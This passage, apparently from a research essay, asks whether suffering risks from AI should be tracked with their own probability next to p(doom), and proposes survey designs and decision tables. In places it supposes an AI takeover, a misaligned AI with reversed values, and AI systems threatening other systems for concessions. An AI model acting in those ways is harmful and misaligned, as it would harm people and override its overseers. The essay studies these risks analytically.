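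William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, asked attendees at the same event to rank nine areas for a highly capable person who could work on any of them. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they might not be typical. They ranked the concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second. S-risks were not on the list, and three related subjects came last: the wellbeing and rights of AI systems, acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other), and space governance.

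In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill doubts that AI safety was ever mainly about extinction. He thinks humans would probably survive an AI takeover until at least 2100, and AI would spread into space either way, so AI safety work is about who shapes the future. If he is right, the 1,000 alignment and control researchers are already trying to prevent bad futures as well as extinction, though few focus on the futures with the most suffering.

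The gap in attention between extinction and other long-term dangers seems to have narrowed, but s-risks have gained less attention than concentrated power has. Even concentrated power gets far less than AI safety, which MacAskill estimates receives 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, after adjusting for quality. Some of the new attention helps with s-risks indirectly, because preventing an AI-backed dictatorship would also prevent s-risks caused by a cruel dictator. It does much less to prevent those caused by conflict between AI systems or by a democracy that mistreats digital workers.

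One reader suggested that concern about s-risks had caused the change, since people whose priority is avoiding suffering worry less about extinction. Hutchinson doubted this because longtermists were already discussing s-risks before 2015. She also thinks the strongest arguments for worrying about s-risks involve misaligned AI, which would be a reason to work on alignment rather than on human rulers.

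80,000 Hours now tends to raise s-risks in pieces about other topics. Of the 11 items tagged "s-risks" in its archive, only the 2022 profile has the term in its title. The three from 2026 are podcast interviews about whether AI or humans will seize power first, why the character of AI systems matters, and how aligned AI could still destroy democracy.

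## Should s-risk be tracked as a number of its own?

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* collects prominent people's p(doom) estimates, and Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts such estimates by whether each person thinks outside control of AI would be enough. Both pages warn that definitions and time periods differ. No comparable list seems to exist for s-risks, and nobody seems to ask a panel for s-risk estimates every year. Calls for a separate s-risk figure are informal and come mainly from posts and comments on internet forums.

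### Requests so far

At least one interviewer distinguished extinction from suffering long before p(doom) became a common question. In his 2011 answer, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called prolonged suffering "quite unlikely", according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum post, makes the most explicit proposal. It urges people to ask AI leaders for their "P(suffering)" as well as their p(doom), mainly as a means of persuasion. The post concedes that suffering risks are less likely than extinction. But it argues that powerful people have grown used to warnings of death, and that the thought of their children in endless pain might make them slow down. One reader doubted that warnings fail for being too mild, since they already involve the death of everyone's children and grandchildren. Another objected that s-risks are more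 speculative than extinction, and that comparisons with hell would make them sound like religious prophecy in scientific language. The author replied that religious overtones might help with the Trump administration.

*P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* covers a narrower risk, severe suffering among people alive when a superintelligent AI takes over, or among simulations of them. Its author hoped this narrower focus would interest people who don't share longtermist moral views. The post gives no overall probability, because nobody knows what goals a misaligned AI would have. For one route to such suffering, an AI that maximises the opposite of human values, a footnote gives an informal estimate by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo of 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten.

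*We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym* (Guthmann, October 2022) instead proposed a separate term for extinction risk. It suggested "e-risk", "d-risk" or "a-risk" (for annihilation), because people kept writing "x-risk" when they meant extinction. One reader preferred to keep "x-risk" for extinction and use "doom" for everything terrible, including s-risks. Every p(doom) estimate would then already include s-risk, but nobody could tell how much of the total it made up.

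Reporting a second number also has a precedent. In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, proposed p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills at least about 1% of the population. He thought literal extinction very unlikely but found a catastrophe much easier to imagine, so a single figure for doom would have made him look unworried.

### What a separate number could add

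Two people can have the same p(doom) and want to prevent quite different things. In *Taboo P(doom)*, one person expects an AI to kill people for their atoms. The other expects humanity to lose influence slowly, while everyone lives well and only the vast potential of the future is lost. These futures probably call for different precautions. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025) considers a future in which an AI leaves humanity the Solar System and keeps the other reachable galaxies. Many people wouldn't call this doom, but it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% could therefore put the chance of existential catastrophe at 90–98%.

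A reader of *Taboo P(doom)* suggested dividing outcomes by whether humans die out and by whether the future achieves much of value. Those four categories would still group an empty universe with one full of torture, since neither achieves anything of value. Separating them requires two more categories for futures that are worse than nothing, one where humans die out and one where they survive.

The usual objection is that s-risks are a subtype of existential risk, so a separate label is mostly a bid to make them seem more important. When a commenter argued this under Guthmann's post, Guthmann replied that a clear name can also help people give a subject less attention, and that s-risks may not all be existential risks. The objection seems weak where different outcomes call for different work. Doctors, for example, record strokes separately from other causes of death because they treat them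 differently.

A second reason to publish a figure is that people who never hear one may act as if it were zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic. But as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains, a standard description of a risk covers what could happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Publishing the probability without the severity could make neglect worse, because a reader who sees only "10%" for extinction and "0.1%" for s-risks may well forget about the second, even if she thinks an s-risk would be so much worse that the two matter equally.

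Numbers can also bring disagreements into the open. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that everyone makes claims about the future, often in words like "negligible" that others interpret very differently. A person who says "0.001%" makes a claim that others can challenge. The benefit is smaller when people agree on a number for different reasons. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* compared this to two people at a party who each report the average of an unknown set of numbers. If both say "seven", they will think they agree, even if their sets have nothing in common. Similarly, if two people give an s-risk 1%, one could be thinking of cosmic factory farms and the other of a sadistic dictator.

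Finally, repeated estimates can show change. Hickman gives the example of a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast was 34% on 15 December 2021 and 45% on 28 January, and it rose to 70% overnight on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, newspapers carried confident articles on both sides.

That question was clear and was answered within weeks, and relevant news arrived almost daily. A yearly s-risk figure would have none of these advantages, so changes in wording or in the panel could easily be mistaken for changes in the world. In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, one person gave a 2.5% chance to a drastically worse future, then raised it to 4% after reading a note that clarified the question, which would look like a 60% increase in danger on a chart.

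### Objections to publishing one

S-risk is hard to track because people define it in four different ways, but people still track p(doom), which has the same problem. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count the disempowerment of humanity as doom, although many surveys combine it with extinction in one question. A tracker could keep to one definition, as AI Impacts has largely done with its questions. Its figures would then be comparable with each other, but readers who define "s-risk" differently would still misunderstand them.

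A more basic criticism is that such figures have no basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), contrast them with estimates of asteroid risk, which use physics and records of small impacts to calculate how often large ones occur. They call subjective probabilities of extinction from AI "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%.

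The figures for s-risks could vary even more. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* mentions a rule that halves a goal's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. If a goal that involves sentient minds takes more than 200 digits, an AI has less than a 10<sup>−60</sup> chance of having that goal at random. Kokotajlo's 1 in 30,000 concerns a different way for an AI to end up with a terrible goal, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but using one or the other as a guide to s-risks in general would give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 10<sup>55</sup>. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* also expresses doubt that an AI's goals would be random, since people train AI on human tasks and human writing.

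A good record on other forecasts also doesn't show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. The first is better, but with a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting the difference. The number grows with the fourth power of the precision required, so detecting a forecaster who never goes below 0.1% would take about a trillion. Many of the s-risk estimates people argue about are in this range.

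Hickman replies that Narayanan and Kapoor have implicit forecasts of their own. They recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" without specifying the range, and they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay added that if the probabilities are so uncertain, policies should also work well if the risk is high, not only if it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy, where a government has to justify restrictions to people who disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, who include most of the people who would use an s-risk estimate now.

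Yudkowsky's objection goes further, because he dislikes turning intuitions into probabilities at all. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote in 2008. He would rather hear what minimum policy someone thinks is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than hear their p(doom). His critics answered that policies reduce risks without eliminating them, so the question also needs a target probability, such as a risk below 1%. Asking what minimum policy would prevent s-risks would raise the same problem, but an AI developer might still learn more from the answer than from a percentage alone.

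A published figure can also influence later estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that later forecasters will start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament and adjust them slightly, especially if organisers reward them for predicting each other's answers. Estimates would then converge without any new evidence. S-risks have so few published figures that the first prominent one could easily become the standard answer. Organisers could reduce the effect by collecting each person's estimate before showing any others and by publishing the full spread, but people could still read last year's results. One LessWrong user leaves numbers out of posts because about half the comments would otherwise be about the number.

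*Stop talking about p(doom)* describes a social form of the same problem, in which a high p(doom) becomes a sign of group membership and opponents dismiss everyone who states one. In the comments, one reader complained that p(doom) also encourages fatalism, because it sounds like a constant of nature when it depends on what people do. The remedy is to ask forecasters for two figures, one for a world that takes specified precautions and one for a world that doesn't. For s-risks, this would be more informative than any single total because it would show how much forecasters expect the precautions to reduce the risk.

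The remaining objection is that an s-risk figure could frighten readers. *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* opens with a content warning, and one commenter put another warning above an idea that might make readers more afraid for themselves. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* tells readers that fear of suffering risks should not lead them to end their lives. A percentage would spread much further than a forum post. Axios described an "online panic" after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, although the post also drew lawmakers' attention, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for his colleagues. An s-risk figure could frighten people just as much without giving them anything to do about it.

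Publishers can limit this harm by reporting the figure without vivid scenarios, and by explaining that most of the potential victims are animals or minds that don't yet exist. Leaving out the scenarios also helps with the worry that publicity might give cruel people ideas, because a detailed account of which threats would work best against an AI that cares about people might contain instructions that a probability doesn't. Both concerns are stronger objections to using s-risks to scare politicians than to including a table in a forecasting report.

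### Would any value change a decision?

Aryeh Englander, a doctoral researcher whom Marcus quotes, suggests a test that avoids much of this argument. People care about p(doom) because of particular decisions, so they should first work out which probabilities would change those decisions. If someone would act the same way at any probability between 10% and 90%, and is confident that the truth lies in that range, a more exact estimate is useless to her.

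A funder who divides money between s-risks and extinction is one person who might need the number. On the model from the previous section, the best division is proportional to the importance of each problem. If extinction has a 10% chance and both kinds of work are equally effective, the share for s-risks depends on their probability and on *k*, the severity of an s-risk on the scale where a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0:

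| Probability of an s-risk | Share if *k* = 1 | Share if *k* = 100 | Share if *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

For a funder with a *k* of 100, the range that matters is roughly 0.01% to 1%, where the share rises from 9% to 91%. With a *k* of 1, the probability has to approach 1% before s-risks deserve much money. With a *k* of 10,000, almost any estimate in the table leads to the same decision. Whether the forecast is worth paying for therefore depends on the funder's values. Uncertainty about those values also limits how exact the forecast needs to be, since someone unsure whether *k* is 1 or 100 learns little from a forecast that is accurate to within a factor of two.

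An AI developer faces a similar choice when deciding which failures to guard against first. Suppose a safety team has time for only one of two projects. The first would cut the chance of an AI killing everyone by half a percentage point. The second would halve the chance *p* of an AI with reversed values, and in the cases it prevented, humanity would die out instead. On the same scale, the first project is worth 0.005 and the second is worth 0.5 × *p* × *k*, so the second is better if *p* × *k* is greater than 0.01.

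With a *k* of 100, the threshold is a probability of 1 in 10,000. That falls within Kokotajlo's range of 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 3,000, so a better estimate could change the decision. The same is true for any *k* between 30 and 3,000. A developer with a *k* of 1 should choose the first project wherever the probability falls in that range, and one with a *k* of 10,000 should choose the second. But if a simple test for reversed goals takes an afternoon, the team should run it without waiting for a forecast.

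Some people want to set a level of risk above which advanced AI should not be built. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, the median respondent thought a p(doom) of 1% was enough to make building it unacceptable, but only a handful of people answered, and the author's own limit was 80%. *AI and non-existence* asks whether readers would accept even a 0.5% chance of hell in return for a chance of heaven. A person might tolerate a higher risk of extinction than of torture, and would need two separate numbers to express this.

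A threshold has no effect unless somebody acts when the estimate crosses it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given p(doom) estimates of about 10–25% while their companies kept developing AI. An s-risk estimate would probably have no more effect by itself. A funder or developer could commit in advance to act on one, for example by promising to fund a programme on AI conflict if the median estimate from an agreed panel exceeded 0.1%.

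The test also needs a lower limit, below which a risk can be ignored. *Thinking long-term, vast and slow* considers ignoring any risk to humanity below one in ten billion, since that means less than one expected death, but notes that the limit falls to 10<sup>−46</sup> if 10<sup>46</sup> future lives are at stake. The informal 1 in 30,000 is far above both limits, and the theoretical 10<sup>−60</sup> is below both.

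Passing the test once isn't enough to justify tracking, which means repeating the survey regularly. If the estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.11% in a year, a funder with a *k* of 100 should raise the s-risk share from 50% to 52%, a change hardly worth the cost of a survey. A tenfold rise would matter, but it would probably follow a major discovery, for instance about machine consciousness. It might make more sense to repeat the survey after events like that than every year.

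### Four ways to ask

The simplest design is a single p(s-risk). A draft question might be:

> What is the probability that, by the year 3000, humans or their AI systems will have caused more severe suffering than all humans before 2026 experienced?

The deadline and the human baseline make this question clearer than most questions about doom, but it still counts a flourishing galaxy in which a tiny minority suffer terribly. It also combines outcomes of very different severity. One forecaster might answer 1% because of a moderately cruel digital economy, and another because of an AI that maximises pain. A funder would need a different *k* for each, so the single number has the same fault that critics find in p(doom).

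A second design sets several thresholds of scale and intensity:

> What is the probability that, by the year 3000, sentient beings will have spent at least (a) 10<sup>12</sup>, (b) 10<sup>15</sup>, (c) 10<sup>20</sup> years in pain so bad that they would rather be unconscious?

Forecasters could answer the same three parts again for pain so bad that the victims would rather die. The answers must not increase from (a) to (c), so organisers can easily spot careless ones. The answers also show what size of disaster a forecaster is worried about. For example, someone who answers 5%, 1% and 0.01% thinks modest disasters are more likely than enormous ones.

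To add up the answers, we can count each outcome at the lowest threshold it meets. The three figures then imply about 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> expected years of suffering from the smallest class, 10<sup>13</sup> from the middle one and 10<sup>16</sup> from the largest. This total is unreliable because the largest class contributes 99.9% of it and depends entirely on the 0.01%, the answer people are worst at giving. The question also assumes that somebody can tell what a digital mind would prefer, even if its developers have trained it never to complain.

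A third design asks for a probability distribution over the value of the whole future:

> Suppose the best future you can realistically imagine is worth 1 and an empty universe is worth 0. Divide 100% probability among futures worth more than 0.5, 0 to 0.5, −1 to 0, −100 to −1, and less than −100.

This contains everything a decision maker needs, because it covers good futures as well as bad ones. But each answer mixes a forecast with a moral view, so people with different exchange rates would put the same events in different bands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that the formula for expected loss doesn't supply an agreed value for humanity's future. Forecasters could instead describe physical outcomes and let each reader apply her own *k*, but that would be a more detailed version of the second design.

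The chance of extreme losses also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses an exponential distribution as a simple case, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is e<sup>−λ*x*</sup> and the average loss is 1/λ. The chance of a loss more than 20 times the average is then e<sup>−20</sup>, or about two in a billion. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.5, it is about 0.2%, roughly a million times higher. The most severe s-risks lie in the tail, and five broad bands can't show which shape a forecaster has in mind. More bands would help only if people could fill them in. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a detailed chart of people's views on AI in 2023, which *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* describes as too complex for anything but an occasional exercise.

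The last design gives up on forecasting the s-risk itself and follows warning signs that could appear within years:

> By the end of 2029, will a leading AI developer report that one of its systems, outside a test, threatened to harm people in order to win a concession from another AI system?

People could settle this question and score the forecasters on it. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* makes a related argument that regulators could act before agreeing on the odds of a catastrophe, by responding to systems that make threats, simulate pain or manipulate emotions to keep control. The draft question fails if developers hide such incidents, because a "no" might then mean only that nobody reported one.

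Forecasters would also have to judge how much a sign should change their estimates. If a sign has a 30% chance of appearing in a future that leads to an s-risk and a 10% chance in any other future, an estimate of 1% should rise to about 2.9% when the sign appears and fall to about 0.8% when it doesn't. The 30% and the 10% are themselves guesses. *Dark Speculation* observes that climate scientists can use tested physical models to connect sea levels and temperatures to later damage, but no such models exist for AI. Present trends may also be a poor guide to very different technology. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that even if someone could establish a trend in deaths caused by AI so far, it would only describe today's systems.

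Probability theory sets one limit on these updates. If a sign has probability *q*, its appearance can multiply the estimate by at most 1/*q*, because the chance of the disaster can't be smaller than the chance of the sign and the disaster together. In an example from Hickman's essay, a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a huge AI-assisted cyberattack a 1% chance, then raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after the attack. A sign with a 1% chance can raise the estimate at most a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, so at least one of the sceptic's original figures was wrong. Asking for both figures in advance would have revealed the mistake.

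Warning signs are more useful for the developer's decision than for the funder's, because a developer can respond to a threatening system directly, while a funder still needs some idea of how likely the worst outcomes are and how bad they would be. The second design comes closest to providing this, if forecasters answer it once assuming precautions and once assuming none, and then say how each warning sign would change their answers. The results would fit in a small table but couldn't be reported as a single percentage.
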